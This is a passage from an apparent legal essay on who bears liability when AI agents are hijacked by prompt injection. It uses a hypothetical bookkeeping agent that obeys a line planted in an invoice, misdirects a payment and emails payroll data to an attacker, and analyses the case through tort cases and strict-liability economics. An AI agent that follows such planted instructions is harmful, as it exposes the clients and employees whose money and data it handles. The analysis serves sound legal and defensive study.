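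Strict liability therefore makes most sense where restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. This fits the employees well, because they have no say in which bookkeeper their employer uses and being on a payroll is an ordinary part of life. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that making victims bear a loss serves no purpose if they could not avoid the loss because they did not know an AI system was involved.

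Clients choose their bookkeeper, so if they knew how risky each one was, they would pay more for a safer one, and according to Shavell the liability rule would make no difference to them. If they knew only the average risk, negligence would still produce the right care and the right amount of business. But if they misjudged even the average, they would buy the wrong amount of bookkeeping under negligence, and strict liability would do better. Few clients are likely to know how often agents follow planted instructions, let alone how well their own bookkeeper's agent resists them.

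Another argument against strict liability is that a deployer may not capture all the benefits of its agent. Suppose wide authority also brings $15,000 a year to other people, such as suppliers who get their money sooner. The total benefit is then $105,000, which exceeds the extra $100,000 that wide authority costs. Negligence now leads to the right choice, while strict liability leads the firm to keep a cap it should remove. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a strong objection to general strict liability for AI developers, who would pay for all the harm from their models but receive only part of the benefit.

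Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, recommends subsidizing such benefits while keeping strict liability for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a useful feature that might lead to lawsuits. To do that, a subsidy would have to reward specific features in specific circumstances, and no legislature is likely to create one soon. Herbosch would consider public subsidies or compulsory insurance to cover part of the harm, since reducing liability alone would leave victims with losses they could not have prevented.

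The objection seems weaker for a bookkeeper than for the developer of a general-purpose model. Clients receive most of the benefit of quick bookkeeping, and they pay for it. A hospital whose agent helped control infectious disease would have a better claim to lighter liability, because much of the benefit would go to people who aren't its patients.

Litigation costs may exceed the $10,000 that strict liability saves by making the firm keep the cap. Shavell's survey cites older estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive. At that rate, the $20,000 of expected compensation for the capped agent would come with another $20,000 in legal and administrative costs, twice the saving.

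Strict liability should produce more claims than negligence, but each negligence claim is likely to cost more, because the parties have to argue about fault and settle less often. Shavell concludes that either rule could be cheaper overall. In the bookkeeping example, the two rules would cost the same if every hijacking led to a $500,000 lawsuit over fault, which adds $10,000 a year at a 2% annual chance of hijacking. A dispute about what an agent did and whether its defences were adequate might well cost that much, because experts for both sides would have to read long logs.

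Under strict liability, damages that exceed the harm make a firm too cautious, because it weighs each precaution against what it expects to pay. If courts awarded one and a half times the harm, wide authority would cost the firm $110,000 more than a capped agent, and a firm that gained $105,000 from wide authority would give it up when it should not. Under negligence, a firm that is sure it has met the standard can ignore the size of damages.

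Damages may also be too low. Courts sometimes leave out losses that are hard to measure, and an employee whose bank details have leaked may not think a lawsuit worth the trouble. Suppose victims of a $2 million hijacking recover only $1.2 million. Monitoring now saves a strictly liable firm $36,000 in expected payments but costs $50,000, so the firm buys only the filter. Under negligence the firm still buys both, because together they cost $80,000, while buying only the filter would leave it expecting to pay $90,000 for the filter and damages. Negligence can still lead firms to take enough care when damages are somewhat too low, because a firm that falls short of the standard owes damages for the entire harm, not just the part that monitoring would have prevented.

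If some hijackings are never discovered, courts may be justified in awarding damages greater than the harm. Shavell's rule sets damages at the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay. If victims discover only half of all hijackings, doubling the damages in the discovered cases gives the firm the right incentive. But a court would have to guess the proportion, since nobody can count the hijackings that went unnoticed.

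### When the developer can take precautions too

So far the bookkeeping firm has paid for every precaution. Suppose instead that the developer decides whether to build the $30,000 filter and the firm decides whether to pay $50,000 for monitoring.

If the firm and the developer are both strictly liable and split any loss equally, the developer builds the filter but the firm does not buy monitoring. Monitoring would prevent $60,000 of expected harm, but the firm would save only $30,000 of that. No other split would lead to both precautions, because the firm would buy monitoring only if it bore more than five-sixths of the loss, and a developer bearing less than a sixth would not build the filter.

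Shavell's survey shows that negligence solves this problem if the court sets both standards correctly. When one company is careful and the other is not, the careless one owes the entire $2 million, so each has reason to do its part. The companies could also solve it by agreeing on who does what. A large bank might negotiate this, but a small bookkeeper probably has to accept the developer's standard terms.

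Exempting the developer from liability would give it less reason to build the filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can reduce harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in doing so. Customers may make up some of the shortfall. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which the provider of an AI model is not liable for accidents, but the businesses using the model can pay it for more safety training. But a single bookkeeping firm has little to offer a company that sells to thousands of customers, and would prefer to let the others pay.

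Herbosch wants victims to have a claim against both companies but is less clear about the rule for deployers. He first describes strict liability as necessary to give developers and deployers the right incentives, then concludes that it is too inflexible for deployers. He argues that a deployer's duty should instead grow with what it knows about the agent. He says the ideal rule may come close to strict liability for a deployer that has all the relevant information.

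His concern is real. Making Microsoft's customers liable for EchoLeak would not have fixed the flaw, but would have given them a reason to limit which files Copilot could reach. Differences in what the two companies know also matter more for dividing the loss between them than for deciding whether the victim gets paid.

A legislature could therefore make the deployer strictly liable to victims and let the deployer recover the full amount from a careless developer. In the example, the firm would then buy monitoring, because $50,000 for monitoring plus $40,000 of expected harm is less than the $100,000 of expected harm without it. The developer would build the filter, because $30,000 is less than the expected cost of reimbursing the firm. If the developer added the $30,000 to its price, the firm's total cost would be $120,000, and the firm would also have the right incentive to keep the cap.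 This works only if the court correctly judges what the developer should have done and the contract does not bar the firm's claim.

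## Dittman v. UPMC: negligence when a criminal causes the harm

The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) required its staff to provide Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details. According to a lawsuit that employees filed in 2014, hackers stole this information for all 62,000 current and former employees, and someone used it to file false tax returns. The employees said UPMC had not encrypted the data properly, had inadequate firewalls and did too little to check who was logging in. UPMC replied that even if this was true, it had no legal duty to protect them from hackers.

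Both lower courts agreed with UPMC. The trial court warned of "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits", found no accepted standard for judging data security, and pointed out that a hacked company is itself a victim of crime. The intermediate appeals court saw no need to make employers pay for more security when there was "no true way to prevent data breaches altogether".

In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court overturned both rulings. Under a long-standing rule, anyone whose actions create a risk for others must take reasonable care to protect them from it. UPMC argued that it had merely possessed the data and failed to stop a thief, and the common law rarely makes people liable for failing to protect others from a danger they did not create. But the court held that UPMC had created the danger by collecting the data and storing it on an internet-accessible system without adequate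 security.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) described the decision as the first by a state supreme court to formally recognise such a duty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) thought it might prove an outlier, because intermediate appeal courts in other states had ruled the other way. One of them, in Illinois, refused to recognise a duty to safeguard information after a mailing disclosed the personal details of more than 1,700 former Chicago school employees. The Pennsylvania judges did not decide whether UPMC had been careless. They assumed the employees' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and sent the case back.

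### The hackers' crime and the employees' money

UPMC also argued that the theft was an intervening act, a later act by someone else that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. In Pennsylvania a crime breaks that link unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that its carelessness might give someone the opportunity to commit such a crime. The judges relied on *Ford v. Jeffries*, a 1977 case in which a fire at a dilapidated property damaged the property next door. The building's condition had made wrongdoing more likely, so the wrongdoing fell within the risk its owner had created. The judges applied the same reasoning to poorly secured bank details.

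Companies secure data largely because thieves want it, so a duty to secure data would mean very little if a theft always ended the company's responsibility. The same is true of a duty to protect an AI agent against prompt injection, since prompt injection always involves an attacker.

The employees had lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and many courts refuse to compensate it in negligence, partly because financial losses can spread from one business to the next without any clear limit. The Pennsylvania judges made recovery depend on the source of the duty. A claimant had to sue on the contract if the duty came from a contract between the parties, but could recover purely financial losses in negligence if the law imposed the duty independently. UPMC's duty was independent of any contract, so the employees' claim could go ahead.

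### An English retailer and an empty cinema

An English judge reached the opposite result in 2021. According to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2021), hackers had installed malware on 5,930 sales terminals in the shops of DSG Retail, which runs Currys PC World, and may have accessed data on about 14 million people. One customer, Darren Warren, sued for £5,000. In *Warren v DSG Retail*, Mr Justice Saini dismissed the negligence part of his claim without a trial.

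Deka Chambers' *The proper scope of the Tort of Misuse of Private Information* (2021) gives the judge's reasons for rejecting Warren's negligence claim against DSG. Data protection law already imposed a security duty on DSG and provided for compensation, so he saw no room for a second duty in negligence. He also feared exposing companies to unlimited claims from an unlimited class of people. Finally, Warren claimed for distress, but negligence requires a recognised psychiatric illness when the harm is purely mental.

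The difference from Pennsylvania lies partly in the statutes. Pennsylvania's data breach law only required companies to tell people about a breach, so the *Dittman* court concluded that it did not affect whether companies had to prevent one. Warren still had his claim under the Data Protection Act, and Saini sent it to a lower court. Hunton's *UK High Court Dismisses Claims Following DSG Data Breach* reported that the Information Commissioner had separately fined DSG £500,000 for breaching the statutory security duty. According to Mondaq, the Court of Appeal clarified the scope of that duty in February 2026, after the Commissioner challenged a tribunal decision that had narrowed it.

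English law is also more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. The leading case is *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd; Maloco v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords that English courts follow. Littlewoods bought a disused cinema in 1976 to demolish and replace with a supermarket. Within weeks, young trespassers had started a fire there that seriously damaged a café and left a church beyond repair. The owners of both buildings sued Littlewoods and lost.

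Nobody had told Littlewoods about the trespassers. Lord Brandon thought that if the company had known about them, it should have foreseen what they might do. Lord Griffiths said that only a 24-hour guard would have been likely to prevent the fire, and that requiring one for an ordinary empty building would be "an intolerable burden". The case summary *Maloco v Littlewoods; Smith v Litlewoods* records Lord Goff's broader statement that there is no general duty to prevent third parties from deliberately causing damage.

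Lord Goff allowed exceptions, including where a defendant has assumed responsibility for protecting the claimant or is responsible for a danger that others may exploit. The House of Lords had already held in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) that the Home Office could be liable for its supervisors' own carelessness after young offenders escaped from them and damaged a yacht, because the supervisors knew that the escapers would probably cause that kind of damage.

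Courts have kept the exception for dangers narrow. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (Court of Appeal, 1993, available on BAILII), a thief took a bus that its operator had left unattended with the key in the ignition, and killed a cyclist. The operator was not liable. A bookkeeping firm would cite that case because an agent with access to bank accounts is also a useful machine that becomes dangerous when a criminal controls it. The employees could answer that the firm, unlike the bus operator, invited strangers to direct its machine by setting the agent to read whatever outsiders sent.

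### Suing the bookkeeping firm

In the bookkeeping example, the client whose payment went astray and the employees whose payroll records leaked would need different arguments.

In Pennsylvania the client would probably have to sue on its contract, since the firm's duties to it come mainly from that contract. The employees have no contract with the firm, so they don't face that obstacle. The holding in *Dittman* concerns employers, and the firm isn't their employer. But the court relied on the employer's collecting and storing data in a way that created a risk, which describes a firm that keeps payroll records for its clients too. The employees could also sue their own employer, because it first collected the data.

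In England the client has the stronger negligence claim. English courts also generally refuse to compensate pure economic loss, but they make an exception for professionals who assume responsibility for a client's affairs. It is much less clear that the firm assumed responsibility to the client's employees. *Warren* would also be an obstacle to their claim over leaked data, so they would have to rely mainly on data protection law.

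*Warren* may also matter less for the customer's claim of misuse of private information, an English privacy tort. The judge held that this tort requires a positive act. He compared DSG to a householder who carelessly leaves a window open and loses a relative's bank statements to a burglar, but has not misused them. The judge accepted, however, that a misuse can be unintentional, and in the bookkeeping case the firm's own software sent out the payroll file. The firm would reply that the attacker was using the software. A court would have to decide whether the firm was more like the householder or like an employer whose clerk posts the file to the wrong address.

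The attacker's crime should be a weaker defence for the firm than it was for Littlewoods. Lord Mackay said in that case that the less predictable a third party's behaviour is, the more probable the loss must have been before a court will call it foreseeable. Littlewoods had received no warning, but guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including the US agency CISA specifically describes attackers planting instructions in emails to mislead agents that read them. The guidance was announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). After that date, a firm whose agent reads invoices would struggle to say it had no reason to expect such an attack. Cline, whose agent sorted reports from strangers, was in a worse position still, because a researcher had described the flaw to it directly.

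Abungu (2026) expects companies to argue that they could not have imagined what their AI agents would do, since even experts cannot always explain an agent's decisions. This argument is stronger when an agent causes harm on its own. In a hijacking, the attacker chooses the harmful action, and stealing money and personal data are among the most predictable choices for a criminal.

The remaining limit is remoteness, which excludes losses too far removed from the carelessness. Fraud against the employees is the obvious result of leaking their bank details. But suppose the unpaid supplier stops deliveries and the client then loses its largest customer. The client would find it harder to recover that loss in negligence, because the bookkeeper may have had no reason to know how much depended on one delivery.

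### Would the missing precaution have helped?

Even if the firm was careless, the claimant must show that the carelessness made a difference. Courts usually ask whether proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The invented figures for the yearly chance of a hijacking in the economic example show how this test can defeat a claim.

| What the firm left out | Effect on the yearly chance | Share of losses it would have prevented | More likely than not? |
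|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 10% to 5% | 50% | No, but only just |
| Monitoring, when it had a filter | 5% to 2% | 60% | Yes |
| Filter and monitoring | 10% to 2% | 80% | Yes |
| Blocking payroll access during invoice work | No payroll leak by this route | 100% | Yes, for the payroll leak |

A claimant who can prove only that the firm should have bought a filter would therefore lose if the court had only average figures to go on, even though the filter would have been worth buying. That could change if the invoice has survived, because an expert could test whether the filter catches the planted line. But an attacker who knew about the filter might have written a different line, so the test would not be conclusive.

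A claim based on the agent's permissions avoids most of this uncertainty, because the agent could not have emailed the payroll records if it had lacked permission to open them.

### How much care is reasonable?

Judge Learned Hand's formula, which the economic example used to assess monitoring, comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Under the formula, the owner was negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of having someone aboard, *P* the probability that the barge would break loose and *L* the loss if it did. Lord Griffiths weighed similar factors, without a formula, when he rejected the 24-hour guard in the cinema case.

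The formula is easiest to apply when one side is much larger than the other. Suppose requiring a separate login for payroll costs the bookkeeping firm $2,000 a year, and a payroll leak would cost employees $500,000 and has a 5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $25,000 a year, so the firm should clearly have required the login. Even if the chance were only 0.5%, the expected loss would be $2,500, and the firm should still have required it. It is much less clear whether the firm should have used monitoring.

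The firm may argue that it did what other bookkeepers do. Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most tug operators did not supply radios either. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what reasonable care requires.

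This could matter a great deal for AI agents, because firms are adopting them faster than they are agreeing on how to secure them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the relevant standards as immature. But the radios in *The T.J. Hooper* were cheap and already on sale in 1932. A bookkeeper cannot be expected to install a defence that exists only in a research paper, such as the CaMeL system, which separates an agent's instructions from the material it reads. The comparison becomes fair once the companies that sell bookkeeping agents offer such a defence at a price a small firm can pay.

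Courts will probably use published security guidance to establish which dangers a firm should have known about and which precautions were available, rather than as the legal standard. Obvious sources for expert witnesses include the US standards agency NIST, the software security non-profit OWASP and national cyber agencies. Their guidance is not law, and a court need not treat every departure from it as negligence. If courts made the cyber agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks the legal standard, any bookkeeping firm that let an agent make payments would be negligent, however well it secured the agent.

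### Broad permissions as the breach

The agencies' advice on permissions is more specific and easier to follow. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their examples of excessive access include a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn against checking permissions only when the agent starts up, because an attacker can exploit an approval that no longer makes sense. The bookkeeping firm made a similar mistake if it approved payroll access once, for payroll work, and left it in place when the agent moved on to invoices.

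A claimant could therefore argue that granting the access was itself negligent, without showing that the firm chose a poor filter or missed an alert. This argument would fit the reasoning in *Dittman* well, because giving an agent access to payroll records is an act, not an omission. It would also help the claimant invoke Lord Goff's exception for dangers that others may exploit.

The argument is weaker when the agent needs the access for its task. An agent that pays invoices has to be able to send money, and a court that found it careless to allow this would in effect forbid the service. The claimant would then have to argue that the firm omitted a specific precaution, such as a spending cap or a check on new account numbers. That is an ordinary negligence dispute, and the firm may win it.

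### Is negligence enough?

Herbosch defends existing tort law for AI agents and proposes only limited changes, because he doesn't think AI is so unusual that it needs an entirely new system of liability. Proving what an AI system caused can be difficult, but he compares this to medical malpractice, where courts have found ways to decide cases even though it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Yao is less confident that existing frameworks are adequate, but also thinks the answer depends on factors already used in tort law, such as control, authorisation and foreseeability.

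Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, starts from the similar premise that some of the risk from advanced AI cannot be removed, and would apply American strict liability rules for exceptionally dangerous activities. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

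If the bookkeeping firm took every reasonable precaution and an attacker succeeded anyway, the employees have no negligence claim against it. Herbosch's comparison with medicine is apt, since a patient whom a careful doctor fails to cure has no such claim either. But the patient was already ill and wanted the treatment, while the employees gained little from the agent and never agreed to its use.

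The appeal court in *Dittman* also reasoned from the fact that no precaution prevents every breach, but it concluded that employers should owe no duty. Judge Musmanno dissented, arguing that a duty can be worth imposing even if it does not prevent all harm. That argument also partly answers Hawthorne's doubt. In the economic example, reasonable care prevented four-fifths of the expected harm, so a rule that secured such care would do a lot of good, even though victims would still bear the rest.

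Suppose the firm was careless, but the employees know only that a stranger has their bank details. They need the firm's records to find out what the agent read, what access it had and who ignored which alert. American claimants can usually demand such documents once their case survives an early motion to dismiss. *Dittman* matters partly because, if the firm owes no duty, the court dismisses the case before the employees see those records.

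Getting the records may not be enough. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and also deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider told it to. A hijacked bookkeeping agent could destroy evidence the same way if the firm let it write to its own logs. Even a large company may take time to work out what happened. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and learned of it only after Hugging Face contacted the FBI.

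Cost is another obstacle. According to 4 Pump Court, low-value data claims in England may end up on the small claims track, where the winner cannot recover legal costs. An expert who spends a week reading an agent's logs could easily cost more than the £5,000 that Warren claimed. Herbosch's comparison with malpractice is less reassuring here, because a patient usually knows who treated them and has an injury serious enough to justify hiring an expert.

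Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but change it to help such claimants. The article is described in the ALI Adviser as a "qualified defense" of negligence for the developers of AI models. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow more claims for economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. The article also proposes a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, where a claimant can use the malfunction as evidence of a defect without identifying the exact fault.

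A similar doctrine for deployers would let the employees point to the email that sent out their payroll records and leave the firm to explain it. But such an email is poor evidence of carelessness if careful firms also get hijacked. If courts accepted the firm's explanation too easily, the doctrine would not help the employees, but if they never accepted it, the firm would in effect be strictly liable. Legislatures can choose a middle course by reversing the burden of proof, so that the firm must show it was not at fault.

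### Precautions a court can see

A negligence case depends on what the firm can prove about its care, so the firm has the most reason to take precautions that leave a record. Baker McKenzie advises companies to document the limits on their agents' authority, build in points for human approval, and keep logs, because courts and regulators will expect them to explain what their agents do. Much of this also improves security. For example, a permission setting that blocks the agent from payroll data prevents a leak and is easy to show to a judge.

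Other records may suggest more care than the firm took. If the firm requires a bookkeeper to approve every payment, it can produce a written policy and thousands of dated approvals, but these will not show whether the bookkeeper read the account numbers. Slowing the process so that someone checks the numbers properly might prevent more fraud, but it costs more and may add little to the firm's records.

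## The Morrisons data leak: vicarious liability and the agent that is not an employee

In November 2013 the British supermarket chain Morrisons gave Andrew Skelton, one of its senior auditors, the payroll data of about 126,000 employees to pass to KPMG, its external auditors. He did so, but he also copied the data to a USB stick, and in January 2014 he published the details of 98,998 colleagues on a file-sharing website. He wanted revenge for a verbal warning Morrisons had given him the previous summer. He received an eight-year prison sentence, and 9,263 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

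The trial judge rejected every allegation that Morrisons itself had broken a duty to the claimants. That left vicarious liability, to which an employer's own care is no defence. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held Morrisons vicariously liable for the leak. A five-judge panel of the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020).

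If the firm in the bookkeeping example took reasonable care, the client's employees are in a similar position, because a negligence claim against the firm will fail. Vicarious liability could help them only if a court treated the hijacked agent as something like an employee. Even then they might lose, as Skelton's colleagues did although he was an employee.

### The employer's business or "a frolic of his own"

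Courts ask two questions before holding a defendant vicariously liable, and the first is about the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer. Employment qualifies, and so do some relationships that closely resemble it. Lady Hale's test, quoted in Hailsham Chambers (2020) from a case against Barclays Bank, is whether the wrongdoer is "carrying on business on his own account" or is in a relationship akin to employment. A self-employed plumber who floods a neighbour's flat is in business on his own account, so the customer who hired him is not vicariously liable.

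The second question is whether the wrong was closely enough connected with the wrongdoer's work. The UK Supreme Court treated the two questions separately in *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), an earlier case against the same company. Under the usual test for the second question, which Lord Nicholls set out in 2002, the wrong must be so closely connected with what the employer authorised that a court can "fairly and properly" treat it as part of the ordinary course of the job.

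In Skelton's case, only the second question was in dispute. The lower courts had reasoned that his job was to disclose the data to a third party, that he also disclosed it to the wrong people, and that an unbroken chain of events connected the two disclosures. Lord Reed, who gave the Supreme Court's judgment, disagreed. Publishing payroll data online was not part of Skelton's job. He could not have leaked the data if Morrisons had not given it to him, but an employer is not liable merely because a job provided the opportunity for a wrong.

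Skelton's motive for the leak also mattered. An employer is normally liable for an employee who was furthering its business, "however misguidedly", but not for one who was pursuing only his own interests. Lawyers say the second kind of employee is on "a frolic of his own", a phrase from an 1834 case about a cart driver.

Two cases of violence by employees show the difference. In *Mohamud*, a petrol station attendant ordered a motorist to leave, followed him to his car and assaulted him. Morrisons was vicariously liable because the attendant was still purporting to act on its business when he told the motorist never to come back. In the other case, a police officer in the British Virgin Islands left his post, found his partner in a bar with another man and opened fire with a service revolver, injuring a bystander. The government was not vicariously liable, although it had given the officer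 access to the gun.

### American rules on scope and appearance

American courts reach similar results by asking whether an employee acted within the scope of employment. Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, covers this question. According to vLex's *Section 24 Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2008), the section focuses on whether the employee was performing assigned work or was otherwise subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, so Skelton's conduct would have been outside the scope of his employment.

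The previous edition put more weight on motive. vLex's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008) explains that an act fell within the scope of employment only if it was the kind of work the employee did, happened roughly within the authorised time and place, and was done at least partly to serve the employer. Both editions are awkward to apply to software because they depend on what the employee intended.

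Section 7.08 applies when an employee or other agent uses apparent authority to commit or conceal a tort, even if the agent acts entirely for personal gain. Under the definition in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. For example, a firm can be liable if its bookkeeping clerk emails a client from the firm's address to say that the firm's bank details have changed, then keeps the client's next payment.

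An attacker could make the bookkeeping agent send the same email. If the firm had told clients to deal with the agent, the clients would have good reason to believe the message, and section 7.08 would fit the facts well. The section would not help the employees whose payroll records leaked, because they had no dealings with the agent and nobody deceived them.

### Why English law stops before the second question

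The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, published on 7 July 2026, rules out vicarious liability for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya explains that a defendant can be vicariously liable only for another person who is liable for the harm. Software does not commit torts, so a firm cannot be vicariously liable for an AI agent, however closely the agent resembles an employee.

The firm is still liable for a bookkeeper who uses the agent carelessly. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, compares an employee's wrongful use of AI to any other wrong by staff. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, make the same distinction between the tool and the employee using it.

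Oddly, employees have a weaker claim for the same loss if their firm has replaced a human clerk with an agent. If a clerk carelessly emails the payroll file to a stranger, the firm is liable to the employees whose data it contains, however well it supervised the clerk. If an agent sends the file, those employees must prove that the firm itself was careless, unless the firm owes them one of the rare non-delegable duties.

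Lord Nicholls thought vicarious liability fairly placed the risk on businesses because the victim would otherwise have a remedy "of doubtful value" against an individual employee. This reason seems to apply even more strongly to an AI agent, since the victim has no remedy at all against software. But the Taskforce was describing existing law, not proposing reform, and according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it accepted that without fault the risk of harm generally "lies where it falls".

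To extend vicarious liability to AI agents, a court would need a hypothetical test, such as whether the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human employee had done it. The court would then have to decide what sort of employee a hijacked agent resembles.

### Rogue, deceived or borrowed

The firm would argue that the agent resembles Skelton. He had legitimate access to payroll data and sent it where his employer would never have wanted it to go, and the hijacked agent did the same. Emailing payroll records to a criminal did not further the firm's business, so on this comparison the firm is not liable.

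Skelton knew what Morrisons wanted and set out to harm the company. He bought an untraceable phone and tried to frame a colleague. A hijacked agent has no grudge or interests of its own, and it follows a planted instruction as if it were genuine. It is closer to a clerk who receives a forged email from the managing director asking for the payroll file. The clerk is trying to do the job, so sending the file is closely connected with the work.

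That resolves the second question in the employees' favor, but they must still prove a tort. A clerk who took reasonable care and was deceived by an excellent forgery has not been negligent, so there would usually be no negligence for which the employer could be vicariously liable. A negligence claim therefore depends on what counts as reasonable care for an AI agent.

A court could hold the agent to the standard of a human clerk. A clerk who followed an instruction on a supplier's invoice to email the client's payroll records to an unknown address would be plainly careless. The firm would therefore nearly always be liable for the payroll leak, and the rule would come close to strict liability. Liability for the diverted payment is less clear, because a careful clerk might also pay an invoice with convincing but false bank details.

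A court could instead compare the agent with similar agents. Even the most resistant model in the later hacking competition sometimes followed planted text, so one hijacking does not show that an agent fell below their standard. The employees would then lose many cases they would win under the human standard.

Yao has proposed a "Reasonable Agent" standard that falls between the two. A court could check whether an agent meets it by looking at how the system works. The standard would require an agent to get confirmation before any step that is irreversible, financially significant or likely to affect outsiders, and to keep tamper-evident logs. The bookkeeping agent would fail because it emailed the payroll file without asking anyone. Yao wrote the standard for developers, but a court could apply it to a deployer that had turned off the confirmations.

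The firm might instead argue that the attacker had taken over as the agent's employer. Courts have long had to decide who is liable for a worker whom one business lends to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), the board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships, and the driver negligently injured a man. The hire agreement described the driver as the stevedores' servant, but the House of Lords held the board liable. The stevedores could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, and an employer has a heavy burden to show that responsibility for its worker has shifted.

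This comparison is unlikely to help the firm avoid liability. The attacker told the agent what to do, and the agent used the firm's credentials and tools to do it. The firm also had not lent the agent to anyone, and it would be strange if a thief could relieve an employer of responsibility by giving orders to its staff. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only transfer liability to the attacker, who was already liable.

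The crane driver's case, *Mersey Docks*, may be a better model for the relationship between the firm and the agent's developer. A bookkeeping firm that rents an agent decides which invoices it should process, but the developer's training determines how the agent processes them, including how it responds to suspicious text. In *Mersey Docks*, the business that controlled how the driver worked was liable. On that reasoning, the victims should pursue the developer, and the bookkeeping firm, like the stevedores, would not be liable.

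| If the hijacked agent resembles | Close connection with the work? | Negligence, if a human had done it? | Is the bookkeeping firm liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee with a grudge | No | No, the wrong is deliberate | No |
| A deceived and careless employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A deceived but careful employee | Yes | No | No |
| A worker the attacker has taken over | Probably, since the firm agreed to no loan | Only if the worker was careless | Probably, if the worker was careless |
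| A worker hired from the developer | Yes, but with the developer's business | Only if the worker was careless | Probably not, because the developer is |

The deceived employee is the most convincing comparison because it fits what happens in a prompt injection. A court that adopted it would still have to inquire into carelessness, but it would examine the software's conduct instead of the firm's.

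### One planted line, two results

Yao offers a more detailed way of applying the frolic rule to agents. When an agent replaces its user's objective with a new one, which Yao calls autonomous drift, the user is no longer vicariously liable. The developer is strictly liable instead, on the theory that it designed a product that could drift without checking. A court would identify drift by reading the agent's log and asking whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects what the user wanted with the step that caused harm.

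None of Yao's four worked cases involves a hijacked agent. In one, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at Davos, and it agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The man never authorised the sponsorship, but Yao doesn't count it as drift because it was a means to what he had asked for. Yao compares the man to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. On this view, the man is generally not responsible for the agent's methods, and liability may fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or confirmation.

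In the bookkeeping case, this test would treat two losses from the same planted line differently. The agent sent the money to the wrong account, but the bookkeeper had asked it to pay the invoice, so the client could argue that the firm, as deployer, should have limited the agent's payments. Emailing payroll records has no connection with processing invoices, so it would count as drift, and the employees would have to pursue the developer.

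That is backwards if the aim is to encourage precautions. The payroll leak is the loss the firm could most easily have prevented, by blocking the agent's access to payroll records during invoice work. But a more absurd instruction from the attacker takes the agent further from its task, which strengthens the firm's defence. The employees could still sue the firm in negligence for granting the access. The Taskforce thinks current product liability law in England is unlikely to cover pure software, so they might have no strict liability claim against the developer.

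### Whether agency law fits software at all

A more basic objection is that these comparisons start from the wrong body of law. In a textbook on American agency law, Kleinberger (2011) wrote that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it acts as an intermediary. The Restatement's definition, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), requires one person to agree that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person to consent. Software cannot consent. The word "agent" in "AI agent" comes from computer science and is not evidence of the software's legal status.

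Kolt nevertheless thinks agency law and the economics of delegation help identify what can go wrong when someone relies on an AI agent. The agent may have information its user lacks, or discretion the user did not mean to give it. Kolt is more doubtful about the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which may not work well on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no employee could match.

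One argument for holding employers liable for their employees' wrongs is that it gives them a reason to use their power to train, reward and dismiss staff. This argument is weaker for deployers of AI agents, because a bookkeeping firm cannot make its agent more careful by threatening to dismiss it. But it still applies, because liability gives the firm a reason to choose a different agent, monitor what the agent does and restrict what it can access.

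Comparing an AI agent to an employee with a single employer leaves out the developer. Lee (2025) notes in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that developers have persistent and extensive influence over what an agent does for its user, though users may not see it. Lee calls these developers the agent's shadow principals and argues that current agency law cannot deal with them adequately, but would adapt that law rather than abandon it.

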